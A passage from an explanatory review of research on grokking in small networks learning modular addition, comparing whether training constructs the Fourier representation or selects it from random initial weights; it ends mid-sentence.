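Restricted and excluded loss both depend on knowing the five key frequencies, which could be identified only after training because no frequency is special in the table of sums. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, researchers typically work out the completed mechanism first and then measure it in earlier copies of the network. In some tasks, however, the relevant pattern is known in advance. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies the same two measures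 to a task whose rule corresponds to one fixed checkerboard pattern over a 48 × 48 grid of inputs, so a researcher knows which pattern to keep or remove before training begins.

The curves could not have been used to forecast the jump, because at epoch 5,000 no one would have known which five waves to keep. Nanda and colleagues also say that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

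Defining progress in hindsight also makes the word "progress" less informative. The distance between a network's current weights and its final weights must reach zero by the end of training, whatever happens along the way. A measure that compares the network with its final state will tend to improve for the same reason, so its improvement is not evidence that training was heading toward that state from the start.

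The objection does not affect the order of events, which is a fact about the run even though discovering it required the finished network. Restricted loss began to fall well before epoch 9,400, when the loss on unseen pairs fell. The two losses could instead have fallen together at that point.

Another version of excluded loss does not require the list. It removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the largest resulting loss. Nanda and colleagues report that it gives broadly similar curves, although they do not plot them. A researcher could compute it during training, but only after learning from some earlier network that frequencies are the right thing to remove. To avoid relying on even that knowledge, *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes metrics that make no assumptions about the task's structure. It reports that they still reveal hidden progress but are harder to interpret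 in terms of the task. This is a considerable limitation for the dispute over construction and selection, because a general metric can show that something is forming without identifying what it is.

### Sparsity and alignment during training

A middle course is to assume that waves matter without assuming which ones. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta and colleagues define a measure called Fourier Frequency Density. Take the embedding and find the size $\mu_k$ of its cosine component and the size $\nu_k$ of its sine component at each of the $K = (p-1)/2$ frequencies. The density is the fraction of these components that are more than half as large as the largest of their kind:

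$$\text{FFD} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\mu_k}{\max_i \mu_i} > \tfrac{1}{2}\right] + \mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\nu_k}{\max_i \nu_i} > \tfrac{1}{2}\right]\right).$$

The networks use $p = 97$, so there are 96 sine and cosine components. Their embeddings have 128 entries per symbol. In a random embedding with the same dimensions, the components are all of similar size, and the density is close to 1. If the sines and cosines of five frequencies dominate, the density is 10/96, or about 0.1.

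A companion measure, the Fourier Coefficient Ratio, divides the smaller of the cosine and sine components at each frequency by the larger and averages the results. It falls when a network tends to use pure cosines or pure sines, as happens in modular multiplication. For addition, the ratio stays high and the density falls. For $a^2 + ab + b^2$, on which the network never generalized, the density did not change during training.

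The density gives little early warning, since its curve bends at almost the same point as accuracy levels off. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' sparsity measure, which rose sharply only during cleanup. Sparse weights are mostly a sign that the other frequencies have gone, which happens late. Restricted loss moves earlier because it ignores those frequencies, and the useful waves can already be working while many of them remain.

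He and colleagues measured single neurons instead. They trained their two-layer network of 512 neurons on 75 per cent of the table for $p = 23$, or about 400 pairs, and tracked two quantities. One is the sparsity of each neuron's list of wave coefficients $\nu$,

$$\frac{\sum_i \nu_i^4}{\left(\sum_i \nu_i^2\right)^2},$$

which needs no choice of frequency. A random list of 23 weights scores about 0.12 on average, and a single pure wave scores between 0.5 and 1, depending on its phase. The other is the phase difference $|\sin(2\phi - \psi)|$ at a neuron's dominant frequency, where $\phi$ is its input phase and $\psi$ its output phase. Random phases give about 0.64 on average, and perfect alignment gives 0. (So would a wave exactly upside down, peaking as far as possible from the right answer, but that is not where the trained neurons ended up.)

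The two curves lead He and colleagues to a three-stage account that differs from the one by Nanda and colleagues.

- Memorization lasts until about step 2,200. The training loss drives it, and the weights grow quickly. Accuracy on held-out pairs climbs to around 70 per cent, but this is close to the share of held-out pairs whose mirror image was in the training set, and the network gets the others wrong.
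- From there to about step 10,000, the loss and weight decay act together. The weights keep growing, the dominant frequency in each neuron grows with them, and weight decay prunes the rest. The loss on held-out pairs drops sharply.
- After step 10,000 the training loss is close to zero and weight decay acts almost alone. The weights shrink, and accuracy creeps up to 100 per cent.

By the end of memorization, sparsity had already increased significantly and the phases were roughly aligned. Plots of the coefficients at step 2,200 show one frequency beginning to stand out in each neuron, with noise at the other frequencies. He et al. call this a "perturbed Fourier solution". In their account, the network memorizes with imperfect waves and generalizes by cleaning them up.

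The two accounts also differ on the weights. In the transformer, the total size of the weights fell while the circuit formed and the loss on held-out pairs stayed flat, but in the two-layer network it kept rising while that loss fell. The networks differ in architecture, modulus and share of data used for training, so neither result refutes the other. The difference does suggest that the phase boundaries depend on the set-up, rather than marking fixed stages that every grokking network must pass through.

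### Extracting an algorithm from a network that cannot add

Rough waves may be present by the end of memorization. To test how good they are, Swaroop (2026) cleaned them up by hand in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, a single-author preprint from March.

The network has one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons and is trained on 30 per cent of the table for $p = 97$. Each neuron has separate input weights for the two numbers, so learning the answer to 3 + 8 does not guarantee the right answer to 8 + 3. Swaroop trained one network on correct answers and 18 others on training sets in which between 1 and 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. The experiment used two copies of each network, one saved when it first reached 99 per cent accuracy on its training set, wrong answers included, and one saved at the end of training.

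In the fully trained network without wrong labels, the input weights followed square waves rather than smooth cosines. A square wave stays near a positive value for half of each cycle and near the corresponding negative value for the other half. Its largest Fourier component gives its frequency and phase. A single frequency clearly dominated in 212 of the 256 neurons. In those neurons, the output phase almost exactly equalled the sum of the two input phases, which is the alignment condition that Gromov derived for cosines.

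For the main experiment, Swaroop reduced each neuron to four numbers: a frequency, taken from its weights for the first input, and a phase for each of its three lists of weights. Swaroop then built a new network from these numbers alone and did not train it. Its input weights were perfect square waves and its output weights were perfect cosines, with the same amplitude in every neuron. The table gives accuracy on unseen pairs, in per cent.

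| Wrong training labels | Just memorized: network itself | Just memorized: rebuilt | End of training: network itself | End of training: rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | under 0.01 | 81.3 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| 10 per cent | under 0.01 | 88.3 | 56.6 | 99.5 |
| 20 per cent | 0.02 | 75.7 | 4.4 | 97.8 |
| 30 per cent | 0.11 | 65.0 | 0.23 | 95.5 |

The network that had just memorized correct labels got almost every unseen pair wrong, but a network built from its frequencies and phases got four in five right.

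Its own score is far below chance, which is about 1 per cent for 97 answers, possibly because each answer occurs only once for any given first number and once for any given second number. If 5 + 9 is absent from the training set, no training example pairs the answer 14 with a first number of 5 or a second number of 9. A network that links each number to the answers it has appeared with will therefore tend not to give the correct one.

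An obvious objection is that the experimenter supplied much of the algorithm. The original network has about 74,000 connection weights, and the extraction keeps only 1,024 numbers. The experimenter, who knew the solution, supplied the wave shapes, the equal amplitudes and the rule that a neuron uses the same frequency throughout. These choices matter a lot. Swaroop also built 256-neuron networks entirely from scratch, with random input phases and output phases set to match, and they scored 98.5 per cent without having seen any data.

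But the extraction does not align the phases. Each neuron's output phase comes from the trained weights, and if it were unrelated to the two input phases, the neurons' waves would peak at random answers and accuracy would be near 1 per cent, even if the waves were perfect. The shape of the waves matters much less, since the network that had just memorized correct labels still scores 76.6 per cent with cosines in place of square waves. A from-scratch network with 128 perfectly aligned neurons scores 79.7 per cent. By this rough comparison, memorization had already left the network with phases about as useful as perfect alignment in half its neurons.

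A more serious weakness is that Swaroop reports no control extraction from untrained weights. The phases of a random network are independent of one another, so the same procedure should give a result near chance, but this is only a prediction. The experiment alone therefore can't show how much of the 81 per cent came from training. It also covers only one task, one architecture and one modulus.

The networks with wrong labels add a case missing from the other studies, where the structure always led to generalization in the end. With 30 per cent wrong labels, the rebuilt network's accuracy rose from 65.0 to 95.5 per cent between memorization and the end of training, while the original network's accuracy stayed below 1 per cent. This fits the cleanup explanation, because the network needs its memorized part to reproduce some 850 wrong answers, so weight decay cannot remove that part and its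 noise continues to drown out the waves. The result also strengthens the point about hindsight, since anyone who had used the extraction as an early warning would have predicted a jump in accuracy, and none came before Swaroop stopped the run after 50,000 steps without improvement.

### Present before use

Nanda and colleagues write that during memorization the final network's frequencies are "unused", while Swaroop finds usable frequencies and phases at the end of memorization. Both claims can be true because they concern different things. Excluded loss measures whether the training answers depend on the key frequencies, whereas Swaroop's extraction tests whether the weights contain well-aligned waves once everything else is removed. A weak wave underneath a strong memorized table would do well in the extraction but hardly affect excluded loss.

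Another limitation of excluded loss is that it removes only the five frequencies that the transformer ended up with, so any early waves at the other 51 would count as part of the memorized solution. Swaroop instead used whichever frequency dominated each neuron at the time of measurement.

The networks might also differ. The rough alignment that He and colleagues observed during memorization supports Swaroop's result for two-layer networks, but neither study tested a transformer, which might memorize with less Fourier structure in its weights. In either case, a representation in the working sense has to be in use. The networks that had just memorized had most of the ingredients, including the alignment that a random network lacks, but they were not using their waves to answer unseen pairs.

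Swaroop concludes that grokking does not discover the algorithm but "sharpens one that was already there". "Already" here means by the end of memorization. The earliest copies in the experiment had fitted 99 per cent of their training pairs, so gradient descent had had time to align the phases. The curves of He and colleagues likewise show sparsity and alignment improving as the network memorizes. The timing shows that structure precedes generalization, but not where the structure came from. Constructionists and selectionists both expect these curves to rise, either because training creates the alignment or because it amplifies components that were there at the start. To separate the two views, researchers have to examine the starting weights, for instance by testing whether they predict which frequency comes to dominate a neuron, or whether pruning a random network uncovers one that can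 add.

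## The view that training constructs the representation

Constructionists claim that an untrained network does not represent the numbers as a circle. Its embeddings are not in circular order, and its later layers could not use such an order if there were one. Training creates both the order and the means of using it by changing the weights. Constructionists can still accept that a random network contains waves, and even that rough, usable ones are in place by the end of memorization.

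Plots of embeddings weakly support this view. In Liu and colleagues' transformer, the embeddings formed a circle once the network generalized. While the network was only memorizing, principal component analysis and t-SNE, two standard methods for flattening high-dimensional data, showed no structure. But Liu and colleagues concede that these methods can miss weak structure, and Swaroop's extraction found useful phases in a different network while it was still memorizing.

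A better argument about the untrained network comes from symmetry. The initial weights are independent draws from one distribution, so swapping the embeddings of 3 and 90, or shuffling all of them, gives an equally probable starting network. Initialization can therefore favour the true order of the symbols over a scrambled one only by chance in a particular draw. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient training preserves this symmetry in a two-layer network with independent random weights, which on average learns a relabelled table of sums exactly as easily as the real one. Any systematic preference for the true order therefore has to come from the training pairs.

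### Embeddings as particles

Liu and colleagues offer a theory of how the training pairs impose that order. The theory covers ordinary addition, not modular addition, in a toy model that sums two embeddings and passes the result to a decoder.

Suppose that the decoder is right on every training pair and never gives the same output for two different inputs. If 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 are both training pairs, the decoder returns 14 for both, so the two sums of embeddings must be the same point. Each such coincidence is an equation between four embeddings, $E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8$, and geometrically it makes them the corners of a parallelogram. Liu and colleagues then replace the network's real loss with an effective loss, the average violation of these equations:

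$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{Z_0}\,\Big\langle |E_i + E_j - E_m - E_n|^2 \Big\rangle, \qquad Z_0 = \sum_k |E_k|^2.$$

The average is over all pairs of training examples with equal sums. Dividing by $Z_0$ keeps the spread constant, so the embeddings cannot satisfy the equations by collapsing to a single point. They behave like particles that pull on one another until they reach a regular arrangement.

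In the smallest interesting case, the numbers are 0 to 3, and three sums occur in two ways each, which gives the equations $E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1$, $E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2$ and $E_1 + E_3 = 2E_2$. Any two of these force the four embeddings to be evenly spaced. With only one, the decoder can be perfect on the training pairs while the spacing stays uneven. The theory therefore predicts a critical amount of data, the least that determines the arrangement up to position and scale. For the numbers 0 to 9, which make 55 unordered pairs, it predicts a sharp change at about 40 per cent of the pairs, and trained networks changed at about the same point. Above that point, the theory predicts that more data makes grokking faster, and the measured times agree qualitatively.

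The extension to circles is less secure than it looks. In modular addition, the same equations would make every step from one number to the next identical. Since $p$ steps lead back to the start, each step would have to be zero, which would put all the numbers at one point. On an actual circle, the sums for pairs with the same answer lie along the same line through the centre but have different lengths, so the parallelograms do not close. Liu and colleagues suggest a looser measure of distance, based on which sums the decoder treats alike, but do not work it out.

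The equations also favour the constructionist less than the picture of particles suggests. Put the numbers 0, 1 and 2 at positions 0, 2 and 1 on a line, with the single equation $E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1$. If we leave out the rescaling, gradient descent moves them to 0.5, 1 and 1.5, in the right order and evenly spaced. That certainly looks like construction. But the starting positions are also an exact sum,

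$$(0, 2, 1) = (1, 1, 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1, 0, 1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1, -2, 1),$$

and all that training did was remove the last term. The evenly spaced part was in the random start. Had 0 and 2 started at the same position, there would have been no such part, and the three numbers would have ended up together. The same holds in general for the linearized theory: some components of the initial arrangement decay, and the final line is whatever survives. Liu and colleagues noticed something related in their transformer. When they projected the initial embeddings onto the axes of the final arrangement, some of the structure was already visible.

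So the effective theory explains well why the training pairs determine an arrangement. It is poor evidence that the arrangement has no precursor.

### Reweighting the initial features

The kernel regime provides a more direct test. In this regime the weights $w$ move so little from their starting values $w_0$ that the network stays close to a linear approximation:

$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x) \cdot (w - w_0).$$

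The gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0, x)$ measures how the output for input $x$ would respond to a small change in each weight. These responses are the network's initial features. Training in the kernel regime leaves them fixed and changes only how much each contributes to the output. If the initial features were sufficient, this kind of training would produce a network that generalizes. It apparently doesn't on modular addition, so constructionists conclude that training has to make better features.

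The symmetry argument explains the failure. A kernel measures the similarity between inputs, computed here by multiplying their gradients together, and a model in the kernel regime answers a new pair according to its similarity to the training pairs. In a very wide network, where random differences between individual weights average out, the similarity of two pairs can depend only on whether they share a number in the same position. The pair 5 + 9 is therefore no more similar to 6 + 8, which has the same sum, than to 6 + 7, so training on 6 + 8 gives the model no particular reason to produce the same answer for 5 + 9.

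Gromov claims in his conclusion that random-feature models, including infinitely wide networks in the kernel regime, do not grok modular tasks. His experiments are on networks whose features change, so the claim needs support from elsewhere.

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) use the idea to explain the delay in generalization. "Lazy" training is another name for the kernel regime, and "rich" training is feature learning. They argue that a network groks if its initial features suit the task badly, training starts out lazy, and the training set is large enough for the network to generalize but not so large that it does so immediately. Such a network first fits the training data with its initial features, and later changes them.

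Kumar and colleagues tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is large, tiny changes in the weights can fit the data, and the features hardly change. In a two-layer network trained without weight decay on 90 per cent of the addition table modulo 23, a larger $\alpha$ lengthened the delay and a smaller one removed it. The same was true of the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. In a simpler task with polynomials, Kumar and colleagues also varied how well the initial features suited the target. Networks with worse initial features ended with a lower test loss, because they had to learn new ones.

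This is good evidence that the speed of feature change controls the delay. Kumar and colleagues do not derive how much data or time the transition needs, which they list as a limitation. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally analyzes the same two-stage process, in which the network converges quickly to the lazy solution and then slowly approaches the rich one.

Mohamadi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the data needed by any kernel method that treats relabelled versions of the table alike. For some constant $C$, such a method trained on fewer than $Cp^2$ of the $p^2$ pairs has an expected squared error over the whole table at least half that of a model that always outputs zero. It therefore needs at least a constant share of the table, however large $p$ becomes, because learning the true table is as hard for it as learning all the relabelled versions at once.

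Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a network can generalize from fewer pairs once it leaves the kernel regime. Roughly $p^{5/3}$ of the $p^2$ pairs are enough, a share that shrinks as $p$ grows, if the network separates right answers from wrong ones by a wide margin relative to its largest weight. Gradient training is just as symmetric as the kernel method, so the kernel method is limited by the combination of symmetry and fixed features, not by symmetry alone.

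The bound applies only to kernels chosen independently of the data. The choice may be random, and the error is averaged over such choices. The bound is on squared error, and a model with large squared error might still give the right answer the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues leave a bound on wrong answers as an open problem. The theorem also does not give a useful value for $C$, so it cannot show that 30 per cent of the table at $p = 113$ is too little data for a kernel method.

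They also measured how the kernel changed in real training runs. It barely changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically. This seems hard to reconcile with the rough phase alignment that He and colleagues found by the end of memorization. But the measurements come from different networks, and a kernel can change little overall while a small part of it becomes organized.

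### A learner with no random weights

If features have to change, perhaps they could form without any random stock to draw on. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, tested a learner of this kind, the Recursive Feature Machine. It has no neurons and uses no gradient descent. It measures the similarity of two pairs, for example, by

$$k(x, x') = (x^\top M x')^2,$$

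where $x$ is a list of $2p$ entries made by joining the one-hot codes of the two numbers. The feature matrix $M$ determines which entries count as related. It starts as the identity matrix, under which an entry is related only to itself. Two pairs then have similarity 4 if they are identical, 1 if they share one number in the same position and 0 otherwise. So 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 have nothing in common at the start.

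In each iteration, the machine first fits the training pairs exactly with the current $M$. It then calculates how the fitted function would respond to a small change in each input entry, multiplies the responses for every two entries, averages these products over the training pairs, and uses the square root of the resulting matrix as the new $M$. The new $M$ relates entries that jointly affect the answer, and the next fit uses it to measure similarity between inputs.

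Mallinar and colleagues ran this for 30 iterations with $p = 61$. The training loss was zero at every iteration. Test accuracy stayed near zero for about the first eight and then rose sharply to 100 per cent. As in neural networks, this required enough training data, and the improvement began to appear at about 25 per cent of the table. The block of the feature matrix that relates the first number to the second gradually became circulant, meaning that each row repeats the row above it, shifted by one place. (A mirror-image version shifts the other way.) The block's distance from this pattern fell almost linearly during the first ten iterations, before the test loss had improved much.

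Multiplying a wave over the $p$ symbols by a circulant matrix changes its size and phase but not its frequency, so a machine with such a matrix compares pairs through their Fourier components. Mallinar and colleagues prove that one version carries out the Fourier algorithm exactly, but that version learns from the complete table and uses a separate, hand-chosen matrix for each answer. They conjecture that the trained machine works for the same reason.

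They also supplied the structure in advance, by transforming the inputs with a random circulant block. An ordinary kernel machine given these inputs learned addition without re-estimating anything, and did better than the machine that had to find its own features. Two-layer neural networks trained on 17.5 per cent of the table reached perfect accuracy within several hundred epochs with the transformed inputs, but had not done so after 3,000 with one-hot inputs. Almost any circulant block works, which suggests that an untrained learner lacks the circular order itself and not a particular set of frequencies.

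This is arguably the best piece of evidence for construction. The machine starts from the identity matrix, in which the block that later becomes circulant is all zeros. Selectionists can always find waves in random weights, but this block contains no wave for the machine to amplify. Only the choice of training pairs is random.

The result from Mallinar and colleagues shows only that construction is possible. Unlike their machine, a neural network starts with random weights and may well use them. They also reject the lazy-to-rich transition as a general explanation of grokking, because their machine's features improve from the first iterations, with no lazy phase. Most measures of feature learning also rose early in their neural networks, although for addition the circulant pattern appeared only after a delay.

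### Theories of how features emerge

A neural network's features change in response to its remaining error. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, divides this process into three stages for a two-layer network trained with squared loss. At first, the signal reaching the hidden neurons is mostly noise, and the output layer fits the data using their random features. Weight decay then leaves a small error that carries information about the correct answers back to the hidden neurons, and each neuron learns a feature independently. In the last stage, the neurons interact, which pushes similar ones apart and directs learning towards features that are still missing.

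The middle stage has an exact description. Let $S_c$ be a neuron's total activity over all pairs whose answer is $c$, and let $\bar S$ be the average of these totals. Each neuron climbs the energy

$$\mathcal{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c (S_c - \bar S)^2,$$

which is large when the neuron is much more active for some answers than for others. Tian proves that, for neurons that square their input, the complete table and an odd modulus, every local maximum of this energy is a single frequency. A short calculation makes this plausible. The energy is a sum over frequencies, and each frequency contributes the product of its power in the neuron's two lists of input weights. If a neuron divides both lists equally between two frequencies, each contributes a quarter of what one undivided frequency would, so its energy is half as large.

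This result is stronger than the handwritten solution, which shows only that waves would work. Here single waves are the only local maxima a neuron can converge to, and the table of sums determines where those maxima are. The maxima are separate and equally high, so the starting weights still determine which one a neuron reaches. The proof assumes that the neurons do not yet interact. It also requires a hidden layer that is large but not infinite, because in the infinite limit the signal vanishes and no features form.

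*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) presents a theory of the order in which features appear. It approximates training from very small weights as two alternating steps, in which inactive neurons turn towards the most useful feature available and active ones then reduce the loss. For modular addition with squaring neurons, the theory predicts that the network learns frequencies one at a time, starting with the strongest in the input code. An experiment with $p = 20$ used a code built from three waves of sizes 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned them in steps, and its neurons formed groups by frequency with their phases spread out, as predicted. The input code can therefore determine the order of learning, whatever the random initial weights are. This source of preference disappears with one-hot codes, in which every frequency has the same strength.

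The newest of these theories deals with the kernel itself. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, ask what error remains once the training pairs fit. For any direction in the space of outputs, let $\Lambda$ be the kernel's strength there, meaning how readily small weight changes move the output that way. They prove that weight decay of strength $\lambda$ leaves a fraction

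$$\frac{D\lambda}{\Lambda + D\lambda}$$

of the target unlearned in that direction, as long as the kernel stays fixed. ($D$ depends on the architecture and is 2 for their two-layer network.) If $\Lambda$ is nine times $D\lambda$, a tenth of the target remains as error, and if the two are equal, half remains. The largest relative errors are therefore in the directions that the current features represent worst.

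That error then changes the kernel. For a single Fourier direction in which the target has size $y$, Pracher and colleagues derive the approximation

$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt} = 2\lambda\left(\frac{a\,y}{\Lambda + 2\lambda} - \Lambda\right).$$

The first term is growth driven by the error, and the second is shrinkage from weight decay. If $a$ is positive, $\Lambda$ grows even from zero, which would support the constructionist view. However, the theory assumes that $a$ is positive without proving it. Here $a$ measures how strongly the error changes the kernel, and it depends on the network's current weights.

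Pracher and colleagues tested the theory by training two-layer networks on an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates and weight decays. As predicted, time to generalization was inversely proportional to the product of the two. They point out that linear models with fixed features show the same scaling, so the timing is not evidence of feature learning. They also observed that the kernel's Fourier structure kept developing after training accuracy had levelled off, which is more relevant to feature learning.

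### Insufficient or absent?

The main objection to the kernel argument is that if reweighting the initial features fails, this shows only that they are insufficient as they stand. The network could still have started with a useful part to amplify. Mohamadi and colleagues themselves prove that a wide enough two-layer network in the kernel regime can fit any consistent set of training answers. Its features can therefore express the correct table, but they can also express a vast number of incorrect ones, and they don't favor the correct one. A faint but useful wave among thousands of useless features would be compatible with every kernel result above, and changing the features might simply mean strengthening that wave.

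The objection is sound, but it also applies to any scrambled order of the symbols. Because of the symmetry of the initial weights, a random list is a sum of waves over those orders too. If faint waves in the true order count as the beginnings of a circle, the network also starts with the beginnings of every other circle, and the training pairs must determine which one develops.

Amplification also fits some parts of the solution better than others. He and colleagues calculate how the output weights of a squaring neuron change early in training on the complete table. Apart from a small error term, the weight for answer $j$ changes at a rate proportional to

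$$\sum_k \alpha_k^2 \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k j}{p} + 2\phi_k\right),$$

where $\alpha_k$ and $\phi_k$ are the size and phase of the neuron's input wave at frequency $k$. The phase $2\phi_k$ is exactly the one that alignment requires. Output weights that start at zero would receive aligned waves from the first update, with no earlier alignment to strengthen. The size $\alpha_k$ is another matter, since a frequency missing from the neuron's input weights contributes nothing to the sum, and this is where selectionists can appeal to the growth of initial frequency components. On this calculation, a neuron gets its frequencies from the random weights, but training makes the alignment.

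## The view that training selects from what initialization supplies

If a frequency missing from a neuron's input weights contributes nothing to its output weights, the random initial weights limit which frequencies the neuron can use. Selectionists claim that these weights also determine which frequency it will use. If so, a researcher should be able to predict from a neuron's initial weights which frequency will dominate it at the end of training.

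Predicting that one neuron will end up with frequency 14 and the next with 35 is much riskier than saying that the random weights contain waves, which is true of any list of numbers.

### Lottery tickets and random walks

In online discussions in 2022, researchers asked how gradient descent could assemble a mechanism whose parts seem useless on their own. A periodic pattern in the embedding reduces the loss only if later layers use it, and they cannot use it before it exists.

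On the lottery-ticket explanation, a randomly initialized network contains many weak, partial mechanisms superimposed on one another. Gradient descent strengthens those that happen to help slightly, while the rest fade. As each part of a mechanism improves, the other parts become more useful, so growth accelerates. On the random-walk explanation, the weights drift randomly until they happen to form part of a mechanism, and only then does gradient descent strengthen it. This explanation doesn't assume that useful parts are present at initialization.

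The steady progress that Nanda and colleagues measured is evidence against a long random walk but not against a short one. One participant objected that the two explanations look alike once weak versions of all the parts exist. The person who replied conceded that a winning ticket present at the start is hard to distinguish from one that first appears during the first 200 steps of training.

The favoured evidence for lottery tickets was the structure that Liu and colleagues had noticed when they projected their transformer's initial embeddings onto the axes of the final ones. In *Some thoughts on Grokking*, Kitouni describes an animation of this projection for addition modulo 59, in which the numbers form a rough circle very early, with only local errors in their order. Kitouni, who worked with Liu on the effective theory, infers that a good arrangement is probably there from the start and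 that training mostly removes what obscures it. The early circle is also better in wider networks.

However, the animation uses a viewing angle taken from the trained network, and a wide random embedding looks fairly circular from some angle for almost any order of the symbols. It would be stronger evidence if it were compared with scrambled orders, each viewed from its own best angle.

### Which circles survive

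In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) used statistics over many runs instead of a single animation. Their network joins two embeddings of 128 entries each and passes them through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. With $p = 59$ there are 29 possible frequencies, each corresponding to one circle. The "signal" of a frequency is the squared size of its wave, summed over all 128 entries. At the start, all 29 signals are similar in size. After training, three to five circles remain, and the signals of the rest have shrunk almost to zero.

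Ding and colleagues hypothesize that the circles compete for limited resources, as species do, and that the fittest survive. To test whether a stronger initial signal makes a circle fitter, they trained 50 networks from each of 10 random embeddings, varying the hidden layers' random weights and the choice of training pairs. Frequencies with stronger initial signals survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85, though strong ones sometimes died out.

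A correlation could come from something else that varies with the signal, so they also edited the embeddings. They enlarged or shrank one frequency in a random embedding, left the others alone, and trained as usual. The edited frequency almost always survived when it was much stronger than the rest and rarely survived when it was much weaker. Because the edit came before the first step and changed the outcome, at least part of the ticket is in the initial embedding, which largely answers the doubt about the first 200 steps.

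The second measure of fitness is how fast a frequency's signal changes in the first few training steps. Weight decay makes all the signals fall, but those that fall more slowly are more likely to survive. A linear classifier using the signal and its rate of change at step 4 distinguished survivors from the rest with 83.8 per cent accuracy. But with three to five survivors out of 29, predicting that no frequency survives would be right 83 to 90 per cent of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless its sample had a more even mix. The rate of change also depends on the training pairs, not just the random initial weights.

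#### Resources

More circles survived as Ding and colleagues increased the embedding from 16 to 128 entries, and fewer survived as they increased weight decay. With no weight decay to eliminate frequencies, all of them survived and the network failed to generalize.

More frequencies also survived training when the modulus was larger. Ding and colleagues count the modulus as a resource because it sets the number of rows in the embedding table. The network may instead need more frequencies, since McCracken and colleagues proved that the number sufficient for a given lead grows with the logarithm of the modulus.

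The circles also depend on one another, which somewhat strains the analogy to competing species. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from a network, the network could not do the task. With two circles the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero.

In another experiment, Ding and colleagues froze the random embeddings and trained only the hidden layers. Loss on unseen pairs was sharply lower when each symbol's embedding had more entries than there were symbols. They explain that to read the value $\cos(2\pi ka/p)$ off the embedding of every symbol $a$, a later layer needs a weighted sum that satisfies $p$ linear equations. With at least $p$ entries to weight, a solution almost certainly exists, so they conclude that good circles exist at initialization. But the same argument applies to a circle with the symbols in any scrambled order, or to any other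 list of 59 values. It shows that later layers could extract a circle, which is close to the weakest sense of "already there".

#### Revived frequencies

The results hardest to reconcile with the selection view come from the same experiments. Ding and colleagues built embeddings in which two frequencies were strong and all the others had a signal of one millionth. The stronger of the two always survived, but training sometimes revived frequencies from the near-zero group.

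They then set some frequencies to exactly zero. When they kept only the frequency that was strongest at the end of an earlier run from the same embedding, the network rebuilt others from zero and finished with four circles. When they kept the two strongest, it used only those two and reached a very low loss faster than the unedited network. When they kept one or two randomly chosen frequencies, it had difficulty learning and finished with at least three circles.

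The contrast between the two strongest and two random frequencies supports selection, because it shows that some starting frequencies serve the network better than others. The revivals count against the idea that training can only choose from the waves in the embedding. A selectionist can reply that the hidden layers kept their random weights, which could have favoured one absent frequency over another. But training still added the embedding's wave at that frequency.

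#### The ecological equations

Ding and colleagues also tried to describe the circles with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which model a prey population $x$ and a predator population $y$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x - \beta xy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \delta xy - \gamma y.$$

The products $xy$ stand for encounters between the two species. A version with 29 "species" fitted the recorded signals almost perfectly, but it had so many adjustable terms that it overfitted. Over a whole trajectory, its errors accumulated and the calculation became unstable.

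Dropping the products worked better. In the simpler equation, the rate of change of each signal $x_i$ is a weighted sum of all the signals plus a constant:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j + b_i.$$

A negative $A_{ij}$ means that circle $j$ suppresses circle $i$, and a positive one means it helps. Some pairs compete and others cooperate. The fit remained reasonable even with a method that forces most of the weights to zero, so each circle seems to interact with only a few others. The fit covers only the first 1,000 of 30,000 steps because little happens after that except weight decay.

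Losing the product terms makes the process look less like natural selection among existing species. In the predator–prey equations, every term in a species' growth contains its own population, so an extinct species stays extinct. In the linear equation, the constant and the other circles can raise a signal from zero, which fits the revivals. The fit also doesn't forecast the survivors from the starting weights, because a researcher has to watch the signals during a run before estimating $A$ and $b$.

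### The race inside a neuron

He et al. derive a separate forecast for each neuron from the training rule. They call the process a lottery ticket mechanism, after the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a random network contains a small subnetwork that can match the whole network when trained alone. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) link that hypothesis to grokking in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*. In He et al.'s version, the tickets are frequencies inside one neuron.

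Every neuron starts as a mixture of all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies. For each frequency, its ticket consists of three numbers:

- the input magnitude $\alpha$, the size of the wave in the neuron's input weights;
- the output magnitude $\beta$, the size of the wave in its output weights;
- the misalignment $D = 2\phi - \psi$, where $\phi$ is the input phase and $\psi$ the output phase.

At $D = 0$ the neuron's wave peaks at the correct sum. At $D = \pi$, half a turn away, it is upside down.

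The analysis assumes very small starting weights, so all the scores are initially close to zero and the network gives every answer a probability of about $1/p$. At this stage, reducing the loss amounts to raising the correct answer's score relative to the average score. How much a neuron can contribute to that depends almost entirely on its own weights, so each neuron develops independently. The frequencies within a neuron also develop independently, because the product of two waves of different frequencies sums to zero over all the symbols. "Competition" is therefore a slightly misleading word for this stage, since the winning frequency does not suppress the others.

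For each frequency the growth equations are

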